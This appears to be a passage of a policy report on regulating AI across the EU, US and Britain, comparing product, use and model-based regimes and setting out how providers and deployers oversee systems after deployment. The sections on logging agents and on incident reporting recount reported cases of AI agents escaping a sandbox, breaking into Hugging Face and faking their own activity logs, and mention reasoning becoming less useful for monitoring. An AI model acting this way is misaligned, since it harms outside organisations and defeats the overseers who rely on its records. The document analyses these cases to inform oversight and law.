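European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, reports that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

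The high-risk rules also exempt a system already on the market before the start date, unless its design later changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, one lawful sale before that date exempts every later copy of the same design. A private employer could therefore buy a new copy of a recruitment tool in 2029 and have none of the high-risk duties, provided the vendor sold the first copy in November 2027 and had not significantly changed the design since. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. An assessor should ask for the date of first sale and a history of design changes.

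### Duties of general-purpose model providers

A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give the companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two, unless the model poses systemic risk.

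The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model. Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or reach are comparable.

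The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties apply regardless of how customers use the model.

Many providers show compliance by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the code's rules on who inside a company should answer for systemic risk. A provider has to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the owners, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. An assessor can ask to see the provider's safety framework,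 which has to describe who does what.

Signing the code is weaker evidence of compliance than following a harmonised standard (one the EU has formally recognised), because only a standard creates a legal presumption that the provider complies. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

The Commission has begun to ask questions under these rules. After the incidents of summer 2026, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself. For now, an assessor who relies on a provider's compliance with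 the Act is relying largely on the provider's own claims.

### Paragraph 12 and products sold for everything

The high-risk rules depend on the use a provider intends, which makes them hard to apply to a product with many possible uses. Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 deals with this problem.

To determine a system's intended purpose, the European Commission would read all of the provider's documents together, including its instructions, contracts, usage policy and advertising. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system would count as high-risk. This applies especially where the system is clearly capable of a high-risk use and someone can be expected to use it that way.

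Suppose two vendors sell the same language model with the same instructions. The first describes its product as a sorter for security alerts and states in every document that customers must not use it to evaluate employees. The second calls its product an assistant for "security, personnel and everything else" and mentions no limits. Under paragraph 12, only the second product is high-risk.

If the second vendor's website still shows a manager using the assistant to compare staff, the Commission would rely on the website, even if the terms of service rule out that use.

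A provider might object that the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider has specified, and that it never mentioned recruitment. The Commission could reply that a company advertising a tool for any office task has specified recruitment too. This reply is convincing if the advertising gives examples from a high-risk field. It is less convincing if the provider only calls its product an assistant, and a court might take a narrower view than the Commission.

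The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, the consultation was extended to 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final version does not appear to have come out by 24 November, when Uuk's newsletter covered the Commission's latest documents without mentioning it. An assessor should check the Commission's website for a final version before relying on the wording of paragraph 12.

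The Omnibus has already made a similar idea binding law for one kind of harm. From 2 December 2026, a provider may not sell a system that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers a general system, whatever its stated purpose, if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of its abilities and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

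### How a deployer becomes a provider

Providers have an obvious reason to exclude high-risk uses. If a customer ignores the exclusion, Article 25 of the Act can move the provider's duties to the customer.

A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. In the first case, the companies involved can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.

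Users of general-purpose AI are most likely to fall into the third situation, because it requires no technical work. Suppose a hospital buys the first vendor's alert sorter. The hospital's personnel department notices that some employees cause many alerts, and starts using the labels to decide whom to discipline. Annex III lists monitoring and evaluating workers, so this change of purpose makes the hospital the provider of a high-risk system, and it must do a conformity assessment and write documentation. Data Protection Report gives the similar example of a company that sets up an agent to sift CVs.

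The hospital would struggle to write that documentation, because it did not build the system or train the model. The Omnibus therefore strengthened the original provider's duty to help. That provider must hand over enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. A provider that fails to do so can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

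But the original provider has no duty to help if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exclusion therefore keeps the product out of the high-risk class and frees the vendor from assisting a customer who puts it back in. The hospital would have all the duties of a provider but little of the information needed to meet them, so in practice it should get the vendor's agreement first or choose another tool.

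Another part of Article 25 might help the hospital. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its models, tools or components, and the agreement must cover information and technical access. The hospital could argue that the vendor is now its supplier, but it is unclear whether that argument could restore a duty that the exclusion had removed. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point.

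### When several firms shape one model

Epic developed and sold its own sepsis model, so it was easy to say who was responsible for it. The alert sorter could involve several organizations. One company trains the language model, and another fine-tunes it on security data. The vendor adds the instructions and the filter, a security contractor runs the product under its own brand, and the hospital uses it. If the product labels a real attack as false, the fault could lie in the original training, the fine-tuning, a badly worded instruction or the hospital's decision not to check closed alerts, so each company could plausibly blame another.

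The AI Act assigns these companies different roles. The company that trained the original model is the provider of a general-purpose model, the vendor is the provider of a system, and the hospital is a deployer. The firm that fine-tuned the model is harder to place. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission suggests treating such a firm as the provider of a new model if its fine-tuning used more than a third as much computing power as the original training.

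Very few firms will reach that level. For the model with 200 billion parameters above, a third of the original training compute is 6 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^20 operations, roughly 17,000 times less. The firm would have to train on five trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Yet small amounts of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, as Sasaki and colleagues found with medical training. If the finished product is not high-risk, the AI Act may not specifically require anyone to check for that damage.

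Other law fills part of this gap. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It lets an injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. A company that has only lost money can't claim under the directive and has to rely on its contracts.

The Omnibus also divides supervision. The Commission's AI Office supervises both the model and the system if the same corporate group made them, with exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and some other fields. Otherwise, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the system. For example, one authority would generally supervise an alert sorter that OpenAI built on its own model, but two would be involved if an independent vendor built the same product on that model.

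An assessor should map the chain of companies and record what each one changed and which role it accepts. It is a bad sign if two companies each name the other as the provider. The contract should also specify who must pass on news of model updates, since a vendor that follows every instruction it receives can still be unprepared for a change it wasn't told about.

### The four examples under EU law

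An automated driving system is classed as high-risk under the AI Act, but most of the high-risk duties do not apply to it. Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, must meet both the Act's requirements and their own safety law. Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains and, since the Omnibus, machinery. Article 2(2) exempts these products from nearly all of the Act, so their own laws apply instead. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those laws.

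For cars, this means type approval. A national authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, and the manufacturer must then build every vehicle to match. Under a 2022 EU regulation, the manufacturer of a fully automated car must describe the car's operational design domain and show through documents, scenarios and physical tests that the car drives safely inside it. National traffic law decides where such cars may operate. The Omnibus also lets member states set up schemes for testing AI in Section B products, including cars on public roads.

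The label still matters because it shows which features future vehicle rules must address. The European Commission counts lane assistance as a safety component, even if the manufacturer sells it as a convenience, because a fault could steer the car into a collision.

**The intrusion detector** is usually not high-risk. Annex III covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply. According to Recital 55 of the Act, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components in this category. A detector on a hospital's office network is even less likely to be covered, because the category does not include hospitals.

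McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes that a system outside the critical infrastructure category can still be high-risk through the product route. The Commission reads Recital 55 the same way in its draft. A detector inside a medical device could be a safety component if its failure would endanger patients, for instance by letting an intruder change a pump's dose or cutting the pump off from its controls.

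The word "solely" could also cause trouble for detectors with more than one purpose. If a water company's detector watches for both intruders and worn-out pumps, and shuts a pump down when it finds either, its purpose is no longer only cybersecurity. Even a detector used only for security deserves caution if it can block commands to physical equipment. The Act's articles define a safety component partly by the danger its failure would create, and a recital only helps to interpret the Act and cannot override its articles.

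The detector's main product duties come from another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which classes intrusion detection systems as important products and requires an outside check of their security. Its main duties start in December 2027. The law covers whether attackers can break into the detector. It does not limit false alarms or require the detector to catch a given share of attacks.

The provider of the **general-purpose language model** has the four basic duties, and the systemic-risk duties too if training the model used more than 10^25 operations. If the same company sells the model as a chatbot, the chatbot is a system with its own duties, so the company must make sure users know they are talking to a machine and mark generated content so that software can recognise it. If the company also advertises the chatbot for every purpose, the full set of high-risk duties could apply under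 paragraph 12.

**The alert sorter** is built on a model subject to those duties, but few duties apply to the sorter itself. Its vendor must take measures to support staff knowledge of AI, a duty that the Omnibus softened. The sorter is not high-risk as long as everyone uses it only to sort security alerts on an ordinary network.

The version that can run commands on the customer's network normally falls into the same class, although it could do far more damage. Its purpose is still cybersecurity, and the Act does not treat a new permission as a new purpose. For the same reason, the law does not specifically require the vendor to test the second version more thoroughly than the first, so a customer who wants more testing has to ask for it in the contract.

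Some narrow systems have far heavier duties than either version. In the EU, a sepsis model like Epic's would generally count as medical device software that needs an outside check, so it would have to meet the medical device rules and, from August 2028, the AI Act as well. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where the two overlap enough for providers to skip a duplicate requirement.

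### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so an assessor starts with the product.

Software is a medical device if the manufacturer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration judges intention from labels, advertising and other evidence. Congress excluded some software in 2016, including certain tools that advise clinicians and let them review the basis for each recommendation. A general chatbot will usually stay outside the device rules if its provider does not promote it for medical use, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. The Commission's paragraph 12 would require more of the provider, which would have to rule out high-risk uses rather than merely avoid advertising them.

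Carmakers in the United States certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. The country has no counterpart to European type approval. The federal standards have mostly concerned equipment and crash protection, and a car can meet them without passing any test of how well its software drives. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California requires permits, which allowed its Department of Motor Vehicles to take Cruise's cars off the road in 2023.

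The capability route exists only at state level. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that use, or plan to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish a report on each new model's intended uses and limits. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

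New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to align closely with California's law, and it uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and 500 million dollars. Illinois lawmakers have followed with their own frontier-model legislation, and a developer should check its thresholds and start date separately.

The threshold in the California and New York laws is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The model with 200 billion parameters, at 1.8 × 10^25 operations, would count as posing systemic risk in the EU but would fall well below the American threshold. The vendor of the alert sorter is outside the American laws because it has not itself used anything close to 10^26 operations, even if the model it rents took more.

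Colorado chose to regulate AI by purpose. Its 2024 law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or medical care. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law focuses on notifying people and giving them an explanation and a human review after an unfavourable decision. It doesn't cover any of the four examples in ordinary use, but it might apply to a Colorado hospital that used security alerts to choose which employees to dismiss.

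These state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so an assessor should confirm that a law is still in force before counting on its protection.

### Britain

Britain has no general AI law and no legal duties that start at a given amount of training compute. Existing regulators apply current laws to AI. The medicines regulator, for example, treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. AISI tests leading models, but developers take part by agreement.

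Driving is the exception, because the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be authorised as well as approved in the ordinary way. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the self-driving feature may operate, which gives the operational design domain legal force.

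Each authorised vehicle needs a company that takes responsibility for how it drives. A person in the driving seat who can take over on request is generally not liable for driving offences that occur while the car is driving itself. A car without such a person needs a licensed operator. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information, which would cover conduct like Cruise's. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then.

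The British government must set safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than the average driver used in Waymo's comparisons, but it will be harder to measure without mileage figures for careful drivers. Regulators will probably have to judge much of a car's driving through scenarios and expert assessment, at least until they find a better comparison.

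For the other three examples, British law adds little that is specific to AI. Data protection law applies when a detector or alert sorter processes traffic that identifies people, and operators of essential services have security duties. Neither specifies how a vendor should test the AI.

### The main regimes side by side

The table assumes ordinary use. "Double" means two sets of duties apply to the same product, and "gap" means a risk for which the AI and product laws above give nobody a specific duty.

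| Example | European Union | United States | Britain | Gaps and double coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving system | High-risk in name, but type approval sets the duties | Federal vehicle standards and recalls, plus state permits | Vehicle approval and authorisation under the 2024 Act | Double: approval of the vehicle and permission to operate. Gap: no federal test of driving skill in the US |
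| Intrusion detector | Usually not high-risk; Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027 | No AI-specific duties | No AI-specific duties | Gap: missed attacks and false alarms, even with automatic blocking |
| General-purpose language model | Model duties, and more above 10^25 operations; high-risk duties possible if sold for everything | California now and New York from 2027, above 10^26 operations | No duties for models | Double in the EU if one company sells both model and chatbot. Gap: models below 10^26 in the US, and all models in Britain |
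| The same model as alert sorter | Model duties for its developer, few for the vendor; high-risk if used to judge staff | State duties for the model's developer only | No AI-specific duties | Double in the EU if high-risk. Gap: damage from light fine-tuning, and permission to run commands |

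## Oversight after deployment

The law seldom requires anyone to watch for missed attacks or a bad software update, so oversight of a system in use depends largely on its provider and deployer. Their four tasks are tracking the system's performance, keeping a person able to step in, controlling changes and reporting incidents. McDermid and colleagues observe that safety engineers have historically treated release as the critical decision and given later updates less scrutiny. Giving updates less scrutiny is risky for general-purpose models, because they change much faster than older products and users can adapt them.

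| Task | Narrow system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking performance | Compare outputs with known outcomes | Sample each use separately |
| Human intervention | Safe stop, or review of each output | Limits on actions, with approval for the riskiest |
| Controlling changes | The provider usually makes them and can test them in advance | The model's provider may change it under the deployer |
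| Reporting incidents | Often a visible event, such as a crash | Often a judgement about cause or risk |

### Tracking errors when outcomes are known

A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, and a robotaxi company learns of most crashes almost immediately. Both can compare these outcomes with what their AI systems did and calculate an error rate every month.

Outcomes can be misleading because the system may have changed them. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to treat an infection early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the hospital will record a useful alert as a false one. Someone has to read a sample of the cases to correct for this.

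Analysts using the intrusion detector find out which alarms were false, but they may never hear about an attack that raised no alarm. To measure misses, the customer can keep staging attacks after the purchase and decide in advance how many misses will trigger an investigation. Suppose the detector caught 90 per cent of staged attacks when it was new, and a hired team now stages 30 a month (invented figures). If the detection rate hasn't changed, eight or more misses will occur in less than 1 per cent of months, so eight misses is a good reason to investigate. But if the rate has fallen to 80 per cent, the team has only about a 24 per cent chance of seeing eight or more misses in any one month. The customer should also add up results over several months, or a gradual decline could go unnoticed for a long time.

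Operators can detect some warning signs before outcomes are known. When COVID-19 reached US hospitals, sepsis alerts rose while the number of patients fell, and a hospital could have seen this on the day it happened. Sudden changes in the number of alerts, the average score or the share of missing inputs are easy to monitor and can help operators decide what to investigate, although they don't prove that the system has become less accurate.

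### Stopping a driverless car

An automated car detects that it is about to leave its operational design domain by comparing the weather, its position and the condition of its sensors with the limits its developer has set. A Level 4 car then stops by itself, and remote staff can help it or send someone to collect it. A Level 3 car, as defined in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), instead prompts a human driver to take over, and the driver must be ready to do so at any time.

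Handing control to a human driver is dangerous, because someone who has been reading needs time to understand the road. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes even if the system disengaged up to 30 seconds earlier. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the 30-second window allows for the handover and for confusion about who is driving. Without such a rule, a system that disengaged just before a crash would look safer than it was.

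A self-driving car can also cause harm by stopping. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, and a car that halts in front of a fire station can delay an ambulance without a crash. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA said in July 2026 that self-driving car companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles. As well as counting crashes, an operator should therefore record where its cars stop, what they block and how long staff take to move them.

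### When human review stops working

Many deployers rely on a person to check a system's output before anyone acts on it. This check is weak if the system raises too many false alarms. A security analyst who finds one real attack in every 50 alarms will learn to close alarms quickly, and may close the real one too. Raising the alarm threshold gives the analyst fewer alarms to read, but the system will miss more attacks.

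A system that is usually right causes the opposite problem, because people stop looking for its mistakes. To measure this, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* to read 50 mammograms and place each in a standard category for how suspicious it looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

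Experience helped, but even the experts reached the wrong answer in more than half of the cases with bad advice. The advice in the experiment was wrong far more often than it should be in a product fit for sale, so the results can't be used to estimate how many errors to expect in a clinic. They are still strong evidence that having a qualified person present doesn't amount to an independent check.

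A deployer can measure whether its reviewers are paying attention. If tests show that a system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and reviewers have approved 1,000 outputs without overruling one, they have probably approved about 50 errors. The deployer can also add cases with known answers to the queue, or ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the system's. Recording judgements first takes longer, so it is better suited to cancer diagnosis than to spam filtering. Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the system and enough time to do it.

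### Why a general-purpose model may have no single error rate

A company may use one language model to summarise meetings, answer questions about contracts and draft replies to customers. Each job has its own kind of error, and perhaps nobody will check whether a particular summary left something out.

Even if the company could count every error, the overall error rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose the model gets 2 per cent of summaries and 10 per cent of contract questions wrong (invented figures). If nine requests in ten are for summaries and the rest are contract questions, the overall rate is 2.8 per cent. If contract questions grow to four requests in ten, the rate rises to 5.2 per cent, although the model is no worse at either task. The company might blame the model for an increase caused by a change in how staff use it.

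A better method is to sort requests by use and have someone who knows the subject mark the answers to a random sample from each group. Complaints can add to this review but not replace it, because someone who needs to ask about a contract may not know enough to spot a wrong answer. The company should also look at requests that fit none of its categories, since these may be the first sign that staff have found a use nobody has tested.

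The alert sorter is easier to oversee because each output is a single label that analysts can check. The customer can track its errors just as it would an intrusion detector's, provided the filter and permissions don't change.

### Logging and limiting agents

When a system can act, checking a sample of its output at the end of the week is too late. The break-in at Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Reviewing each action for one minute would take a person about 283 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work.

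Deployers need automatic limits on how many actions an agent may take, how much it may spend and which systems it may contact. They can then require human approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending money. If people also have to approve hundreds of trivial steps, they will soon approve everything without checking, just as reviewers stop checking alerts when most are false alarms.

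Investigators also need a full record of each command the agent ran, the account it used, the data it received, and the versions of the model and instructions. Separate software should keep this record where the agent can't edit it. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents in the July incident had faked parts of their own activity logs. Someone must also watch the record and be able to cut off the agent's access, even at night or on a weekend. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the break-in, but Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down.

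Some developers also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This can reveal a plan before the model carries it out, and METR relied on such reasoning to work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. But in September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. That is a good reason to rely more on records of actions and on limits enforced outside the model than on written reasoning, though deployers should still read the reasoning where the provider makes it available.

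### When the provider changes the model

When a vendor rents the language model in its product, the product can change even if the vendor's engineers do nothing. The provider may replace the model, alter its safeguards or retire the version the vendor tested.

An update that improves a model in general can still make one product worse. Suppose the alert sorter receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are real attacks, and labels 1 per cent of the harmless ones urgent, producing about 100 false alarms. A new version catches slightly more attacks but labels 3 per cent of the harmless alerts urgent, producing about 300 false alarms. If the analysts can read only 150 alerts a day, they may miss more attacks than before.

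The vendor can reduce this risk by using a fixed version of the model, if the provider offers one, and testing any replacement on recent alerts before switching. It can run both versions side by side for a while, showing analysts only the old version's labels. It also needs a way to switch back. The contract should specify how much notice the provider will give and how long the old version will remain available, because the vendor will face the same risk again if the provider withdraws it.

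Customers can check for unannounced changes by sending the product the same few hundred old alerts every week. If many of the labels change, somebody has altered the model, its instructions or the software around it. If the labels stay the same but errors on new alerts increase, the incoming alerts have probably changed.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) helps customers a little by requiring developers of frontier models to publish a new transparency report when they release a substantially modified version. Large developers decide in their own safety frameworks how much change counts as substantial, so a smaller update can reach customers without a report and still disrupt a product like the alert sorter.

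### The FDA's change control plan

Medical devices have a more formal method. Software that learns from new data may need frequent updates, and a full application for each one would be slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets manufacturers get certain changes approved in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the final guidance for devices that use AI. The FDA published a similar draft for all medical devices in 2024, and law firms' summaries of that draft fill in some of the detail. The process works like this:

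1. The manufacturer lists each change it plans to make and, as Ropes & Gray (2024) explain, gives the reason for it.
2. It writes a protocol that describes how it will develop, test and introduce each change. The protocol sets the pass marks in advance. If there are several changes, a table shows which tests apply to which.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.
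4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the device, the plan becomes part of the authorisation.
5. When the manufacturer later makes a listed change, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application.
6. If the version fails, or the change was not in the plan, the manufacturer cannot use this route. It has to follow the ordinary rules, which may require a new application.

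For example, a company might plan to retrain a sepsis model once a year on recent patients, keeping the same inputs and the same kind of score. To use invented figures, its protocol could require that, at each of four hospitals, the new version catches at least 60 per cent of cases before treatment starts and at least one in five of its alerts is a real case. The company sets these thresholds before it sees the new model, so it can't lower them to suit a disappointing result.

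A device manufacturer that rents a general-purpose model would struggle with the first step. According to King & Spalding, the FDA's 2024 draft says that a plan should contain only "a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". A provider's next model may differ from the last in its training data, size, safeguards and abilities. The manufacturer won't know most of these differences in advance, and may not learn them afterwards, so it could hardly describe them in a plan as specific modifications.

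The manufacturer could object that the FDA should judge the device by its results, not by what happened inside the model. The objection is fair for some single-task deployments. Suppose a device uses a language model to sort X-ray referrals into urgent and routine, and software outside the model blocks any other output. The manufacturer can test a new model on thousands of past referrals and set strict pass marks, much as it would for a retrained classifier. The tests would cover the harm the device can do directly, even if they didn't measure the model's other abilities.

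The argument fails for a medical chatbot that answers any question, because nobody can write pass marks for unforeseen questions. The most realistic plan for a device built on a general-purpose model would keep the model fixed and cover smaller changes, such as a new alert threshold or more training examples of the same kind. Replacing the model would need a new review. It is an open question whether the FDA would accept a new base model in a plan for a device as restricted as the referral sorter, so a manufacturer should ask the agency before designing a product that depends on it.

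### Reporting incidents

Other companies can learn from an incident only if somebody reports it. The reporting rules for automated vehicles in the United States are much more specific than those for general-purpose models.

| | Automated vehicles, US | General-purpose models, EU | Frontier models, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Manufacturers and operators named in NHTSA's order | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
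| What | Crashes with listed results, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or disruption of critical infrastructure | Four kinds of critical safety incident, most of which require injury, death or catastrophic harm |
| How fast | Five days for the more severe crashes, and by the 15th of the next month for others | Without undue delay; the Code of Practice sets limits of two to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
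| To whom | NHTSA | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to a suitable authority such as the police |

NHTSA's order gives companies little discretion over which crashes to report. If an automated car is in a crash and any vehicle is towed away, the company must report it within five days, whoever was at fault. The five days start even if the crash is only alleged, so the company can't wait to finish its own investigation. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year on automated driving systems and publishes the data monthly, with some redactions. A company that fails to report faces fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

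The order covers crashes but not near misses or incidents such as a car blocking a fire engine without hitting anything. NHTSA rejected requests to add near misses and total mileage because of the extra work for companies. Without total mileage, assessors can't calculate crash rates from these reports alone. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. The agency is keeping the order unchanged for now and plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

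The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice adds deadlines for its signatories, who have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The provider has to decide whether its model was involved, which is harder than checking whether a car's airbag deployed. There may be several companies between the provider and the person harmed, so the provider may hear about the harm late or never.

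California's law did not lead to a report on the Hugging Face break-in. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody was hurt, which rules out most of the law's categories. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

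The law excludes deception only when it occurs during an evaluation designed to bring out deception. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking, so KQED reads the exclusion too broadly when it gives it as part of the reason for the outcome. METR's finding about faked logs, which came out after the hearing, makes the deception category look more relevant than it did to the official. Even so, someone would have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the developer makes that judgement first. A rule that listed observable events, such as an agent gaining access to another company's systems, would leave much less room for doubt.

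The break-in might fit more easily into the EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. But most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released, and the EU's duties concern models on its market, so it isn't certain that the break-in would count under this category either.

The public learns less about incidents involving models than about those involving cars. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and, according to McGuireWoods (2025), will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. OpenAI revealed the break-in itself and in August asked California to toughen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Other developers may have had similar incidents and not disclosed them. A customer who wants to hear about incidents below the legal thresholds should require notice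 of them in the contract.

### When to assess the system again

A yearly review is too slow for a product that can change overnight. The deployer and vendor should agree in advance which events require a new assessment, who has to notice them and whether the system keeps running in the meantime. These events should be on the list:

- A new tool, permission or connection. The assessor should test what the system can now reach. If the alert sorter gains the ability to run commands, its old test results no longer cover the worst case.
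- New users or a new group of people affected. A sepsis model needs a local test at each new hospital, and a tool built for security analysts may mislead staff who can't recognise a bad answer.
- A new base model, or further training of the old one. The deployer should repeat the accuracy tests and the checks on refusals and hostile input, even if the provider describes the update as minor.
- A new purpose, including one that staff have adopted informally. This may also change who has which legal duties.
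- A change in what happens to the output. A label that once went to an analyst may now close an alert automatically.
- Error rates, alarm counts or input data outside the limits set at the start, or old test cases that suddenly get different answers.
- Reviewers who almost never overrule the system, or who have begun to ignore it.
- An incident or near miss, including one at another company that uses the same model. The deployer should find out whether its own safeguards would have stopped it.
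- The loss of something the original assessment relied on, such as access to logs, a provider's support for an old version or the one employee who knew how to switch the system off.

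## Whether policy should target uses, models or generality itself

Lawmakers have to decide which companies must test and monitor their AI products, and they disagree about what the rules should target. Some want rules on uses such as hiring or driving, whatever the technology. Others would also regulate general-purpose models, because a model can cause harm in many industries or before it goes on sale. A third group thinks generality is a large part of the danger and wants companies to build narrow systems instead. Restricting generality would be a much bigger step than regulating uses or models. The EU already has rules on both uses and models, so people there argue mostly about the balance between them.

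### The case for regulating uses

A regulator of hiring tools knows what to look for, because all such tools can discriminate. A rule for a general-purpose model has to cover a hiring tool, where the main worry is discrimination, but also a writer of children's stories, where it is unsuitable content, and a programming assistant, where it is security flaws. Wang and colleagues argue that such products share only technical properties, such as the amount of training compute, so regulators end up writing rules about those properties, and the rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

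Technical rules can also cover the wrong systems. A bot that spreads misinformation may need little computing power, while a harmless climate model may need a great deal. Companies can also redesign products to escape the rules. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which covered plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations. The resulting crops were outside the rules but may be at least as risky.

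They would therefore allow technical thresholds only under three conditions:

1. Rules on uses are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself.
3. The benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms.

Nuclear power illustrates the first condition. Radioactive contamination is so severe and lasting that governments control the material and the plants before any harm occurs. A requirement that image generators block fake intimate pictures of real people illustrates the second, because the software produces them cheaply, instantly and in large numbers. Facial recognition illustrates the third. Some American states and cities have banned it for certain purposes because they judged its dangers greater than its benefits.

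Despite their slogan, Wang and colleagues accept that catastrophic risks from general-purpose models could justify technical rules. They add that lawmakers should plan from the start to revise any threshold.

They also want regulators to look beyond the AI. A biological attack takes a series of steps, from forming the intention and designing an organism to growing, testing and releasing it. Several steps require special materials or a laboratory, so governments can screen orders, license researchers and inspect laboratories whichever model an attacker used. Regulators then have to work out which of these barriers AI weakens. For example, a model that finds a recipe using uncontrolled ingredients would let an attacker avoid the screening of orders, whereas one that summarises the scientific literature would not.

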